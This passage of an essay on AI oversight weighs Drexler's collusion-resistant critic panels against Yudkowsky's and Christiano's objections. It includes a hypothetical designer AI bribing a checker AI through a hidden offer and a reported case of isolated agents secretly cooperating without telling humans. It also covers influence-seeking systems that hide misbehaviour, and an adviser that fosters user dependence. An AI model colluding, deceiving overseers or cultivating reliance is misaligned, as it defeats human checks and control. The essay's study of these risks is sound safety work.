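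Drexler addresses this worry in section 20 of the report he wrote at the Future of Humanity Institute. He argues that people can get trustworthy answers from a group of systems without trusting any one of them, if they arrange the group so that the systems are unlikely to succeed at *collusion*, meaning secret cooperation to deceive people. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky urged him to publish the idea around 1990. The table lists Drexler's conditions, including one about communication that he added in a later version, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025).

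| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|
| Few systems have to take part | Many systems have to take part |
| It works even if some refuse | One refusal ruins it |
| The systems have similar histories and goals | They have different histories and opposed goals |
| Any two can exchange information | Information flows only through limited channels |
| They decide repeatedly and see each other's actions | Each decides once and sees little of what others do |
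| All of them know these circumstances | They lack this shared knowledge |

Drexler thinks developers have practical reasons to choose the right-hand column anyway. Competing proposers give better answers, varied critics catch more bad ones, and a fixed model with no memory treats each problem as new.

Suppose the ministry hires ten critics to review the fifth electricity plan. They can't contact each other, and each is scored on the faults that engineers confirm. A proposer with something to hide needs all ten to keep quiet. If each independently has a 90 per cent chance of keeping quiet, the chance that all ten do is about 35 per cent. With fifty critics, that chance falls to about 0.5 per cent. But if the critics are copies of one model and all decide the same way, the chance stays at 90 per cent however many there are. Drexler accepts that people must sometimes treat copies as a single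 source of information.

### The designer and the checker

Yudkowsky doubts that such arrangements would work with very capable systems. In item 34 of *AGI Ruin*, he expects that twenty superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with each other but not with humanity, because people can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code.

Item 35 in MIRI's published copy gives an example. One AI designs microscopic machines and has the secret goal of filling the universe with staples. Another checks the designs and has the secret goal of filling it with paperclips. The designer commits to giving half the universe to any system that checks and approves its designs. If the checker can work out from the designer's code that the designer will keep this commitment, the checker gains by approving a dangerous design. The designer needs no information about the checker's goal, and the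 two don't have to communicate.

Yudkowsky also gives a simpler version, in which the designer hides the code for a new superintelligence in its design. This superintelligence will divide the universe between the designer and the checker. A superhuman checker would notice the code, but a person would not. Limiting communication doesn't help much here, because the checker has to read the design, which contains the offer.

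Other critics would see the offer too, and any of them could report it. Suppose a self-interested critic gets a reward *r* for reporting a fault and a share worth *G* if the plan goes through. If *p* is the probability that all the others keep quiet, it gains by keeping quiet when

*p* × *G* > *r*

With nine other critics that each keep quiet 90 per cent of the time, *p* is about 0.39, so the share has to be worth about 2.6 times the reward. A critic that wants as many paperclips as possible would accept far worse odds for a large part of the universe. If the designer and ten critics split the universe equally, each would get an eleventh of it, which is more than any ministry could offer. But a share is worth nothing to a critic that cares only about its score on this review.

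Drexler answered an argument of this kind in a footnote to section 20, three years before Yudkowsky published his list. In the worst case he considers, superintelligent systems infer a great deal about the world from very little information, guess that others like themselves exist, and reason their way into cooperating. He replies that systems this capable would also infer that systems unlike themselves exist, including competitors and adversarial judges, and would then recognise that collusion was risky or infeasible.

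Each argument rests on assumptions that the other side can reasonably question. Yudkowsky's argument assumes that the AI critics have goals reaching well beyond their task, that they can verify a promise from another system, and that every critic able to expose the deal would rather join it. Drexler's argument assumes that at least one critic will refuse, and that people can build such a critic and keep information from leaking between systems. Different goals alone don't ensure a refusal, since the staple-maker and the paperclip-maker have different goals and still find a bargain. A critic with nothing to gain from any bargain would help, but whether training can produce one is again a question about AI psychology in Turner's sense.

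Drexler correctly points out that he claims only that some arrangements resist collusion, while his opponents claim that none do, so counterexamples don't refute him. But the minister needs to know whether her own arrangement is one of the resistant ones. In an online exchange with Drexler, Yudkowsky accepted that relatively weak AI systems might fail to cooperate. One reader whom Drexler had largely convinced still thought that preventing collusion would take careful design and large groups, and that two unconstrained superintelligent debaters would probably collude.

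Yudkowsky also argued in that exchange that systems that watch each other for deception have to think about minds and deception. He preferred a single system that thinks only about its engineering problem, with an alarm that goes off if it starts thinking about minds. He expected even this to fail, but thought it less dangerous. The minister faces a milder form of the same trade-off, because a critic that is good at finding hidden faults in control software could probably also write them.

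### Agents that helped each other

The AI evaluation group METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated and acted together. Most of Drexler's conditions for collusion were present. The agents shared an objective, could all use the same channel and stayed in contact for days. They were also similar. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary that a single internal model was the main one involved and that another accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity.

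The case therefore fits Drexler's account of when collusion is easy. It shows that having many agents isn't enough to prevent collusion, and that systems can get around the isolation their developers intended. It doesn't show that varied critics would collude if their developers rewarded them for exposing each other, because nobody had given these agents that job.

It also raises a problem for arguments based on self-interest. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. According to an online post, *How on earth did OpenAI train a model that is more loyal*, none of them chose to inform a human. A reward for reporting may not be enough if training has made agents inclined to help their peers. Drexler suggests testing for deception by rerunning copies of a system from a saved state and varying what they see. The ministry could use such tests to check whether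 a critic reports a planted fault when another system asks it not to.

### Mistakes that need no agreement

Critics can also fail together without colluding. If they all learned from the same engineering literature, and it barely covers a certain kind of software failure, they may all approve a plan that contains one. Separating the critics or rewarding them for reporting problems won't help if none of them noticed the failure.

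Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar the mistakes of different language models are. Accurate models agree often just because both are usually right, so the researchers built on a measure that corrects for this:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models are each right 90 per cent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right on 81 per cent of questions and both wrong on 1 per cent, so their expected agreement is 82 per cent. If two models with that accuracy actually agree on 91 per cent, the measure is 0.5, halfway between unrelated and identical errors. Goel and colleagues' version also accounts for the models' confidence and counts two different wrong answers as disagreement.

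They had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family, marked a smaller Qwen model right 71 per cent of the time and a more accurate model from Meta only 67 per cent. A critic similar to the minister's planning service will therefore tend to miss the service's mistakes.

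In a separate comparison of 130 models, those with higher accuracy also made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had developed them. That is a problem for a scheme that relies on very capable critics. But the evidence comes from multiple-choice tests, and the researchers warn that their findings are correlational.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among more than 350 models. On one set of four-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. A critic that checks a proposer's answer against its own would approve all of those shared errors.

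### How many critics is a panel worth?

A panel of critics contains less independent evidence than its size suggests. If *k* judges have an average correlation of *φ* between their errors, the panel is worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families and found an average correlation of 0.39 on the main task, so the nine were worth about 2.2. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives a similar result for ten openly available models, which were worth about 3.5 independent judges even when they all agreed.

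These figures are about voting, but one critic is enough if it finds a fault and can demonstrate it, as Drexler says. So how often all the critics are wrong at once matters more. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. But the judges were deciding how two sentences were logically related, and the "right" answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. On some of the 51 items, the judges' answers may have been reasonable readings that most people didn't share.

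The minister also relies on forecasts, where shared errors are harder to measure. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 yes-or-no questions about real events to older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Part of that correlation comes from shared luck. Two forecasters who both correctly give a fair coin a 50 per cent chance of heads will have identical errors on every toss. But all three models also tended to overestimate how likely events were, which luck doesn't easily explain.

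### Does another company's critic help?

Drexler would reply that the ministry should pick critics that really differ. Evidence suggests that this helps somewhat, but that choosing critics from different companies is not a reliable way to get different errors. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), the average correlation between errors was 0.68 for repeated answers from one model, 0.52 for different models in the same family and 0.47 for models from different families.

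Suppose each of two critics misses a share *q* of serious faults, and their misses have correlation *ρ*. Both miss a fault with probability

*q*² + *ρq*(1 − *q*)

If *q* is 20 per cent, two independent critics would both miss 4 per cent of faults. With the correlations above, both would miss about 15 per cent if the second critic was the same model run again, and about 12 per cent if it came from another family. The second critic is worth having in both cases, but the same model brings only about a third of the benefit of an independent critic, and a model from another family brings about half.

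Other studies leave it unclear whether the family matters at all. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) reported separate results for items that judges should have rejected, which matter most for safety. On these items, errors had a correlation of 0.48 within families and 0.60 between them, but the difference was no longer clear after the researchers adjusted for ability and subject. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a large Qwen model's mistakes were more like those of a model from Google's Gemma family than those of a smaller Qwen model. A second stage of checking added 10 points of accuracy where its errors were least like the first stage's and 3 points where they were most alike, though the study compared only six arrangements.

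*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) is closer to the minister's problem because its reviewers had to find errors in documents and code. Two reviews by the same model shared 52 to 62 per cent of their findings, while reviews by different models shared 37 to 46 per cent. Giving the same model different background information did not clearly change what it found. So the ministry probably can't get a varied panel by giving ten copies of one critic different briefings, although Drexler's limits on information might still make it harder for the copies to collude.

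The ministry could plant known faults in old plans and choose critics that miss different ones, rather than choosing critics by company. This would work for the kinds of fault that engineers know how to plant. The ministry would learn much less about how well the critics catch faults that no engineer has thought of, which are the main reason to want a superhuman critic. For some of these, new measurements may help more than another model. If every critic relies on the official river gauge, the ministry could learn more by sending someone to measure the water temperature two kilometres downstream.

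### Warnings that people can't check

Even a critic that sees the fault has to convince someone who doesn't. Suppose one warns that the control software will fail if two particular power stations shut down during a heatwave. The minister's engineers might never have thought of this combination out of the millions possible, but once warned, they can simulate it in an afternoon, and the minister then has a choice she didn't have before.

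A warning that the software will slowly make the grid impossible for people to manage is harder to use, because the planning service may have an equally plausible reply. The minister would then be back to judging between advisers who know more than she does. She also can't assume that the critic is right. If twenty critics each wrongly object to 5 per cent of good plans, and their errors are independent, about 64 per cent of good plans will receive at least one objection.

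She could still reject any plan that draws an objection nobody can resolve. If all five of her plans were good, at least one would get through about 89 per cent of the time, so she would usually still have a plan to use. But critics would probably raise more false alarms about very unfamiliar plans. If each of the twenty critics wrongly objected to 30 per cent of the good ones, only about one good plan in 1,250 would get past them all.

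## What does Christiano's account of failure add?

Critics, tests and vetoes protect people by helping them find and reject harmful plans. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes how people could lose control without approving such a plan. If people fail to build AI that tries to do what they want, he thinks this kind of failure is more likely than one malicious system suddenly overpowering its makers. In the comments, he said his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

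Christiano's essay is about what happens when people keep choosing and training AI systems by results for many years. It doesn't mention Drexler, and unlike Bensinger, Christiano doesn't say that a plan is dangerous in itself.

### Getting what people can measure

Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many arguments and keep the ones that work, because they soon find out how Bob intends to vote. But if they want to help Bob work out whether electing Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants, they have to understand why one choice would lead to a better society than another, and they can't learn that by trial and error. Christiano gives several similar pairs of goals, including reducing reported crimes and preventing crime. In each pair the first goal is already easier to pursue, and he expects machine learning to widen the gap because it lets people search through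 far more strategies.

Advice has the same problem. A planning service can learn from whether ministers liked its plans and from the figures that came in a few years later, but it can't learn from these whether the plans served the country well. Over time, what seems good to the person choosing will shape its advice.

People can correct a bad measure when they notice it, as the minister could by adding a second river gauge. Christiano expects such repairs to work for a while, until the system becomes too complex for people to repair by their own reasoning and they use trial and error for the repairs as well. The ministry might ask an AI system where to put its gauges, then judge that system by whether complaints about the river fall.

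### Ten good plans in a row

In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) described the training loop that worries him. An AI system proposes actions, and people carry them out, measure the results and decide how much they like them. Training then makes the system propose more of what they liked. He argued that the less people understand a field, the more they have to train systems this way.

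Suppose the government chooses a new electricity plan every three years, and after each choice the developers retrain the planning service on prices, blackouts and the minister's satisfaction. At first, 10 per cent of the service's plans move decisions from control-room engineers to software. Those plans score slightly better because software is cheaper, so each retraining multiplies the odds of such a plan by 1.5. They make up 46 per cent of plans after five rounds and 87 per cent after ten. The share never rises by more than about 10 percentage points in one round.

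The engineers slowly forget how to run the grid, but each plan delivers cheaper power than the last, and none does serious harm by itself. A minister could therefore approve all ten and still have a false approval rate of zero. To preserve the engineers' skill, which nobody measures, she would have to reject a plan that is better on every figure she has.

A measure can drift from its purpose even without AI. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, gives the example of CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime and decide promotions. In one year, reported crime in New York was down 80 per cent, while officers said in interviews that the true fall was about 40 per cent. Clarke's source is a podcast, so the figures are rough. Even the lower figure is a real improvement, which would make it harder to argue for abandoning the system.

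### Services that are useful because they seek influence

The second part of Christiano's essay is about systems that try to increase their own influence. Training tests many possible systems and keeps those that perform well. A system that seeks influence will perform well too, because performing well is a good way to gain influence. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. One reason for concern is that many different goals could lead a system to seek influence. But training changes systems gradually, so they might acquire roughly the right goals before they are sophisticated enough to gain much by pretending to have them.

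Christiano expects influence-seekers to start by being helpful, for instance by making "apparently-reasonable policy recommendations" so that more people consult them. The minister would then find it very hard to tell them from honest advisers. If honest and influence-seeking services both produce good results 95 per cent of the time, a long record of good results does not change the odds that a given service is honest. Giving more work to services that seem trustworthy also rewards them for seeming trustworthy.

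Christiano calls attempts to suppress influence-seeking "immune systems". They work only while the people or machines doing the suppressing understand more than the influence-seekers do. Once AI systems can outthink people, the immune system has to be automated, and its components may start seeking influence too. Drexler's critics and monitors are an automated immune system. Christiano's argument doesn't at first need a bargain between AI systems, unlike Yudkowsky's story of the designer and the checker, because a critic could seek influence by doing its job well.

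Punishing bad behaviour might not help. If the ministry catches a service hiding blackouts and penalises it, the service may learn to stop hiding them, or it may learn to make sure nobody finds out. Christiano said in the talk that it was very unclear which behaviour training would produce. He didn't object to AI systems monitoring each other, and he expects them to do so in good futures as well.

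In the worst case, influence-seeking systems behave well until people could no longer recover from many of them failing together. Then a war or a cyberattack sets off a chain of failures. People could also lose control quietly, when leaders give an order and find that the automated institutions under them don't carry it out.

One commenter objected that the systems with the most influence would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have reason to police one another. All the world's leaders could launch coups at the same time, the commenter argued, but that doesn't make it likely. Another commenter replied that something similar did happen in China's Warlord Era, when many military commanders became warlords. The first commenter thought coordination would be difficult among systems as powerful as today's companies but fairly easy among systems as powerful as countries. If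 so, a government has good reason to keep each service small, as well as to have many of them.

### Which parts of the services model survive?

Dividing the work among many services doesn't remove the danger. Christiano says his concern applies equally to reasoning inside a single computer and reasoning spread across "a whole economy of interacting agents". It also applies when engineers adjust an automated company by hand, through trial and error, until it performs better. He thinks that once influence-seekers exist, a messy, distributed world gives them more ways to expand.

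But he allows that avoiding *end-to-end optimisation*, which means training a whole process on its final result, may help because people would understand more of the reasoning and have more control over it. This supports the part of Drexler's scheme that splits planning into stages. The ministry could test a demand forecast against actual demand and a network design against simulated line failures. If developers instead trained the entire chain on the minister's satisfaction, none of the stages would need to make sense to anyone.

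The essay poses a stronger challenge to Drexler's other protections. Critics and monitors may lose their advantage in understanding, and people can revise a plan only if they can tell that it is going wrong. Competition between services is also a form of trial and error, and it can favour services that gain influence, a possibility that Drexler's account of "tropisms" allows for.

Clarke thought the outlook was better if AI took the form of Drexler's services. His example is a police service with limited resources that tries to minimise complaints before the end of the day. It wouldn't run a long campaign to persuade the public that complaining is pointless, though it might protect people better if they don't complain. The researcher Vanessa Kosoy replied that anyone seeking economic, political or military gain has strong incentives to build systems that plan far ahead in the open-ended real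 world. Her point applies to the minister, who wants a ten-year plan. She can give each construction task a deadline, but the service that writes the plan has to plan for the whole decade.

### Would people notice and fix it?

*Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a post from the end of the 2010s, argues from history that people soon notice when a new method doesn't do what they want. For example, the mathematician George Dantzig invented an efficient way to solve a large class of optimisation problems in the late 1940s, and later used it to plan his own diet. He told his wife to serve whatever the computer recommended. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he settled for a common-sense diet.

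The critic also asked why the failure Christiano describes wasn't already visible, since machine learning was widely used. The critic's other question was why machine learning's reliance on easily measured goals should matter more than its other weaknesses, such as its need for large amounts of data. One reader replied that Christiano was describing a world where AI does most of the economy's work, perhaps over 90 per cent, so there is little precedent either way. This reader expected AI to overcome most of its other weaknesses but was less sure it would overcome its reliance on easily measured goals.

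Another reader pointed out that Dantzig's computer only made recommendations, which he could ignore, whereas later systems act with some autonomy and make subtler mistakes. This partly favours Drexler, because the minister can also ignore the recommendations she gets. But anyone can see without training that 500 gallons of vinegar is a mistake, whereas the tenth electricity plan would look like an improvement.

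A commenter on Christiano's essay expected the first part of the problem to be solved by default, because people could use better AI to improve their reasoning. This could well happen in fields where people can check the answers. In other fields, they would have to tell whether the AI was helping them reason or persuading them, which is the difficulty Christiano started with.

People might also notice the problem and still not fix it. Clarke gives the example of electricity. If research showed that using electricity would eventually make the future worse, people would probably look for ways to modify the network, and some would try to discredit the research. They would be unlikely to give up electricity, because society depends on it. AI could become just as hard to give up, especially if medical and business schools closed because AI had taken the jobs they trained people for. Clarke adds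 that a company that stops first will lose out, that those who profit will lobby against restrictions, and that nobody will be sure the world is getting worse while all the official figures improve.

### Does the slow failure need AI that seeks power?

Several of these obstacles delay a repair but don't prevent it. In a later online discussion, one reader went through Clarke's list and argued that nothing on it would cause a permanent catastrophe from misaligned AI unless the AI itself sought power. Dependence on AI isn't a lasting problem if people can still find and correct its faults. For example, YouTube's recommendation system first maximised clicks, and the company later changed it to learn from human feedback.

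Another participant agreed that power-seeking was the main way the problem would become permanent. Without it, bad measures would be a missed opportunity to do better, more like a failing school system. Someone on the other side argued that a story about deceptive, power-seeking AI needs more assumptions than one about bad measures, and that disaster would follow even without those assumptions.

The sceptical reader seems right that the loss of control need not be permanent, but too confident that people could repair the damage. In Part I, people gradually lose the ability to find the faults, so we can't simply assume that they keep it. Still, if nothing resists them, the minister's successors could recover, at great expense, by spending fifteen years training engineers and then taking back the grid. Christiano's two parts are also closer in time than the word "slow" suggests. He wrote in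 the comments that the period in which people could still have acted might be brief, with a takeover perhaps about a year later.

### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, offer another reason why people might be unable to recover, and it doesn't require any AI to seek power. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because voters and consumers deliberately steer them, but also because these institutions need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Labour has earned about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century. If AI does the work, governments and companies will have less reason to care what people want. The paper compares this with states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens.

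This can happen while every AI system does what its users ask. Competition pushes companies and governments to replace people with AI, and those that refuse are at a disadvantage. Kulveit and colleagues also expect the effects to spread, since companies that gain economic power can use it to influence laws and public opinion. They describe politicians who appear to make the decisions but ask AI what legislation to pass, how to write it and even what the existing law is.

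Suppose the minister's country produces 500 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, and households use 150 of them. The plan doubles production to 1,000, and most of the new power goes to data centres. Household use rises to 160, but households' share of the total falls from 30 to 16 per cent. If the data centres' owners also pay most of the country's taxes, the next minister will have more reason to listen to them than to households. She will still choose among five plans, but fewer people will be able to make her choose in their interest.

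Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people still have, limiting the influence of AI and strengthening human control, but say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, welcomed the paper but knew of no good solution either. In an interview, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, compared the possible outcome to what happened to monarchy, in which kings who once held absolute power became figureheads.

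Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios leave out conflict and collective action. In his view, they include feedback that worsens the problem but none that slows it, and they show a society sliding into catastrophe without meaningful opposition. This criticism is somewhat unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and give reasons to think they might fail. But Jedlička is right that those reasons don't prove people would fail. Grid engineers could strike long before the tenth plan, and voters could punish a government that gave their electricity to data centres.

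*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise says that dependence on AI doesn't necessarily lead to disempowerment. People are permanently disempowered only if they lose both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) suggests how that could happen. Institutions delegate decisions to AI because human deliberation seems slow, people lose skills they no longer use, and eventually they can't contest the decisions.

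### How an adviser can build reliance

The most precise response comes from Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, which models an AI that can only give advice and earns approval in every round. It can give its most helpful answer, or a slightly less useful one that encourages the user to rely on it. In Oberman's example, the second kind of answer costs 0.1 units of approval. It raises the share of the time that the user follows the advice from 0 to 1 per cent. Users who rely on an adviser question it less, so this earns an extra 0.01 units in each later round. The adviser values approval 5 per cent less with each round it has to wait, so the total gain over *n* later rounds is

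0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ)

This comes to 0.097 for 14 later rounds and 0.102 for 15, so the best policy is never to encourage reliance in a session of 15 rounds, but to start doing so in a session of 16. With no limit on the session, the adviser would keep encouraging reliance for 64 rounds, until the user followed its advice about 47 per cent of the time. A safety test that examined single answers or used short sessions would miss this behaviour.

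Oberman finds that keeping sessions short removes the incentive, and that an outside cap on reliance limits how much more control the user can lose. Neither measure undoes the effects of advice the user has already followed or stops people's own skills from fading. The model also leaves out users who receive the advice and then form a different plan of their own, as a good ministry often would.

The government could apply the first remedy by changing its planning service every few years. This would help less if the ministry relied on planning services in general, because it would trust the new service as much as the old one from the start. The ministry could check for this by having its engineers run part of the grid without AI for a week each year. If they did worse every year, the minister could use the results to measure a loss of skill that she could not have seen from ten good plans.

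## Is a plan that people can check still strong enough to matter?

The minister could protect herself from hidden faults by accepting only plans whose effects she and her staff fully understand. She might give up some cheap electricity, but her country could manage without it. Yudkowsky thinks humanity would lose too much by following the same rule, because he believes the first people to build very powerful AI will have to use it for something that no human plan could achieve.

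### What a pivotal act has to do

Yudkowsky explained why in the first of the 2021 conversations, a long exchange with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who was more hopeful than Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky expects, at best, a period of three months to two years in which only a few groups have AI that they could scale up to dangerously superhuman levels. After that, he expects too many others to have it and one of them to destroy the world. He thinks somebody has to do something during that period to prevent this, which he calls a *pivotal act*.

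His usual example is to build microscopic machines that copy themselves and melt every GPU, the type of chip that AI runs on. He doesn't recommend this, and he has in mind another act that would be easier to make safe. He uses the example only to show how much power he thinks the job takes.

In the list that MIRI publishes, Yudkowsky argues that a weaker system can't stop other developers from causing a catastrophe. A sponge is perfectly safe, he writes, but building one doesn't stop a rival laboratory from destroying the world six months later. He also argues that no weak pivotal act exists, because if people could stop every reckless developer by means they already understood, they could do it today without AI.

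In item 30, Yudkowsky applies this to checking. If people can't already perform a pivotal act, the AI must have worked out something they don't know, at least that a certain sequence of actions leads to the result they want. He infers that people can't use their own knowledge to predict everything the sequence will do. If they could fully understand the effects of an AI's actions beforehand, the AI would be much weaker than people in that field. He concludes that people can't check any pivotal output.

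The inference has a gap, because a plan can be hard to find even when its effects are easy to predict. If an AI tells someone the combination they forgot, they learn which turns open the safe, but they already know everything that turning the dial can do. Item 30 therefore needs a further premise, that pivotal acts work through parts of the world people understand badly. That is plausible for self-copying machines released into the open air, but Yudkowsky gives less reason to believe it of every act that might be large enough to be pivotal.

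### "Strategically isomorphic to a rock"

Ngo had suggested building general AI systems that state plans without carrying them out. In November 2021 Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who wrote a newsletter about the field, drafted a summary of the debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky and emailed it to them. The published discussion between Shah and Yudkowsky includes the draft and the corrections.

In Shah's draft, Yudkowsky answers that Ngo's suggestion would help only a little. "It is the plan itself that is risky," Shah wrote, because people can cause their own extinction by carrying out a plan that they don't understand and that aims at a goal they didn't mean. Yudkowsky didn't accept Shah's paraphrase as it stood. He replied that the change is no significant improvement if the plans are meant to be powerful enough, in human hands, to save the world. An AI whose plans were too weak to have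 any inhumanly large effect would be "strategically isomorphic to a rock", meaning that it would improve the world's chances about as much as a rock would. He also thought Shah was confused to add that there need be no "agent" that wanted the goal, and said he would rather discuss the subject without the word "agent".

With Yudkowsky's correction, the claim depends on what the plans are for. He could agree that the minister can safely review five ordinary electricity plans and still think her success does not affect whether humanity survives. Drexler wants a way to govern with very capable AI, so he would count her success as part of what he set out to show.

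Yudkowsky also told Shah that people think they can have both power and safety because they keep their descriptions vague. They imagine a helpful AI handing over complete recipes for protein factories when asked how powerful it would be, but giving a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it would be. He proposes naming one output and asking how powerful and how safe that output is. His example is a design for molecular machinery, with megabytes of instructions for how small manipulators should place trillions of atoms. The design is clearly powerful, but no human could check what all the instructions are for.

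### An output that is strong and easy to check

Yudkowsky described one case in which a checkable output might be enough. Suppose aliens promised a safe superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a statement about whole numbers that he judged only mildly beyond human reach. He agreed that people would then have a plausible, though not certain, way to save the world. They could train a system to memorise many shallow patterns of proof and search widely, without understanding mathematics deeply. He said that if proving theorems could achieve a pivotal act in real life, he would want to pursue that ahead of everything else.

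Yudkowsky's example of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that an AI can beat mathematicians at their own work and still produce something they can safely accept. Item 30's claim that a checkable AI must be weaker than people in its field is therefore wrong for mathematics, at least if confirming the result counts as understanding the effects that matter. But in that example aliens save the world, and nobody has named a theorem that would stop a reckless developer. Proofs that widely used software has no exploitable flaws might come closer, since an escaping AI would have fewer machines to take over, but it would still control its own developer's machines.

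Ngo asked how far above human level an AI trained only to answer questions could get before it decided to take over the world. Yudkowsky thought that a system as able as a village idiot, trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, but he was more worried about one as able as Einstein. Ngo answered that evolution had optimised human brains very little for science, so an AI that matched Einstein at science should be easier to build than one equally good at seizing power. Yudkowsky broadly agreed, but expected people who didn't know what the two abilities have in common to overestimate how different they are. He admitted that he hadn't had much luck explaining what they have in common, which makes this step of his argument hard for others to assess.

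### How much strength does safety need?

Shah agreed that the kind of reasoning behind high-impact plans is a major danger, but disagreed about what a safeguard has to achieve. Let *D* be the level of ability at which an AI's plans lead to disaster, and *P* the level at which its plans are good enough for a pivotal act. If *D* is higher than *P*, people can build and use an AI between the two levels. Shah argued that having people carry out the plans raises *D*, because a disastrous plan must then be complicated enough that they don't realise where it leads. He thought it "non-trivially probable" that such measures would raise *D* far enough.

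Item 30 amounts to the claim that *D* is never higher than *P*. Nobody has measured either level, and Shah was claiming only a reasonable chance. His optimism also depended on his expectation that AI systems would move gradually from shallow rules of thumb to deep planning, which would give people some chance to notice trouble on the way. He thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change.

In the 2022 essay in which he defended checking, Christiano also called the idea of a pivotal act misguided. He argued that AI systems that do what people want can reduce the danger by advancing safety research, demonstrating convincingly that unsafe AI is dangerous, and using up the opportunities that an unsafe AI would otherwise exploit to grow quickly. None of these has to be decisive by itself. If the chance of disaster is 10 per cent and each of ten measures cuts the remaining risk by a fifth, the chance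 falls to about 1 per cent. People could check each measure separately, and none would have to be beyond their understanding.

That calculation assumes that each measure reduces the risk left by the others. If all ten influence only careful companies, and most of the danger comes from one careless company, the total risk hardly falls. Yudkowsky makes this point about the rival laboratory. Christiano's list partly addresses this problem, because defences that use up an unsafe AI's opportunities work whether or not its developer was careful.

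Ngo proposed safety research as a pivotal act, in which AI would make progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky answered that this would require AI to write AI code and to model human psychology in great detail, both of which he considers more dangerous than engineering microscopic machines. He wrote to Shah that wanting a safely weak system to do such strong work is like asking for water that isn't wet. Shah thought this might be a major crux and wished the debate had spent more time on it.

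### Can every step be acceptable when the whole plan is not?

Drexler would divide the work into bounded tasks and let people revise the rest of the plan after each one. If reviewers need to understand only the next step, the whole project can go far beyond anything they could have planned or checked at once. That would answer item 30 if approving each step amounts to approving the whole project.

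Checking each step of a plan can miss dangers that arise when steps interact. Suppose the electricity plan has forty steps. Step 7 closes the last gas plants able to restart the grid after a total blackout, which is fine because the hydroelectric stations can do that too. Step 23 lowers the reservoirs in dry summers to protect a river, which is fine if something else can restart the grid. Forty steps contain 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three, and a ministry that reviews each step on its own examines none of these combinations.

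Drexler's arrangement helps here if the reviewers judge step 23 against the grid as it will be after the gas plants are gone. They would then have a good chance of catching this fault, because engineers know how grids restart, but a much smaller chance if the two steps interacted in a way nobody understood.

Revision can also come too late. Suppose the present grid is worth 100, the finished project would be worth 90, and a half-built grid is worth 60. At the halfway point, honest and competent reviewers should vote to continue, because 90 is better than 60. Only the review at the start could have prevented the loss, and only if the reviewers had foreseen how the project would turn out. The minister could insist that every stage leave the country no worse off if work stopped there. This would prevent the loss, but it would also rule out a good transmission line that is useless until the last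 section is built.

Steps can also be too small. In Yudkowsky's molecular example, a person could check any single instruction, such as one that moves a manipulator slightly to the left. But the plan's effect depends on what trillions of placed atoms do together, which no single instruction shows. Dividing a plan helps only if each piece does something that people can judge.

### Rewarding steps by foresight

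Shah later helped to design a training method built around approving steps. He and Sebastian Farquhar were among a group of Google DeepMind researchers who published *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it. At step *t*, the system learns to maximise

*r*ₜ + *γr*ₜ₊₁ + *γ*²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

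where *r* is the reward at each step and *γ*, usually just below 1, discounts later rewards. A system can therefore learn to take an innocent-looking step now because it makes a cheat possible later, even if no person would see the connection. Under MONA, the system learns to maximise only

*r*ₜ + *A*ₜ

where *A*ₜ is an overseer's judgment of how useful the step will be in future. Later results never count towards earlier steps, so all the foresight that training rewards comes from the overseer.

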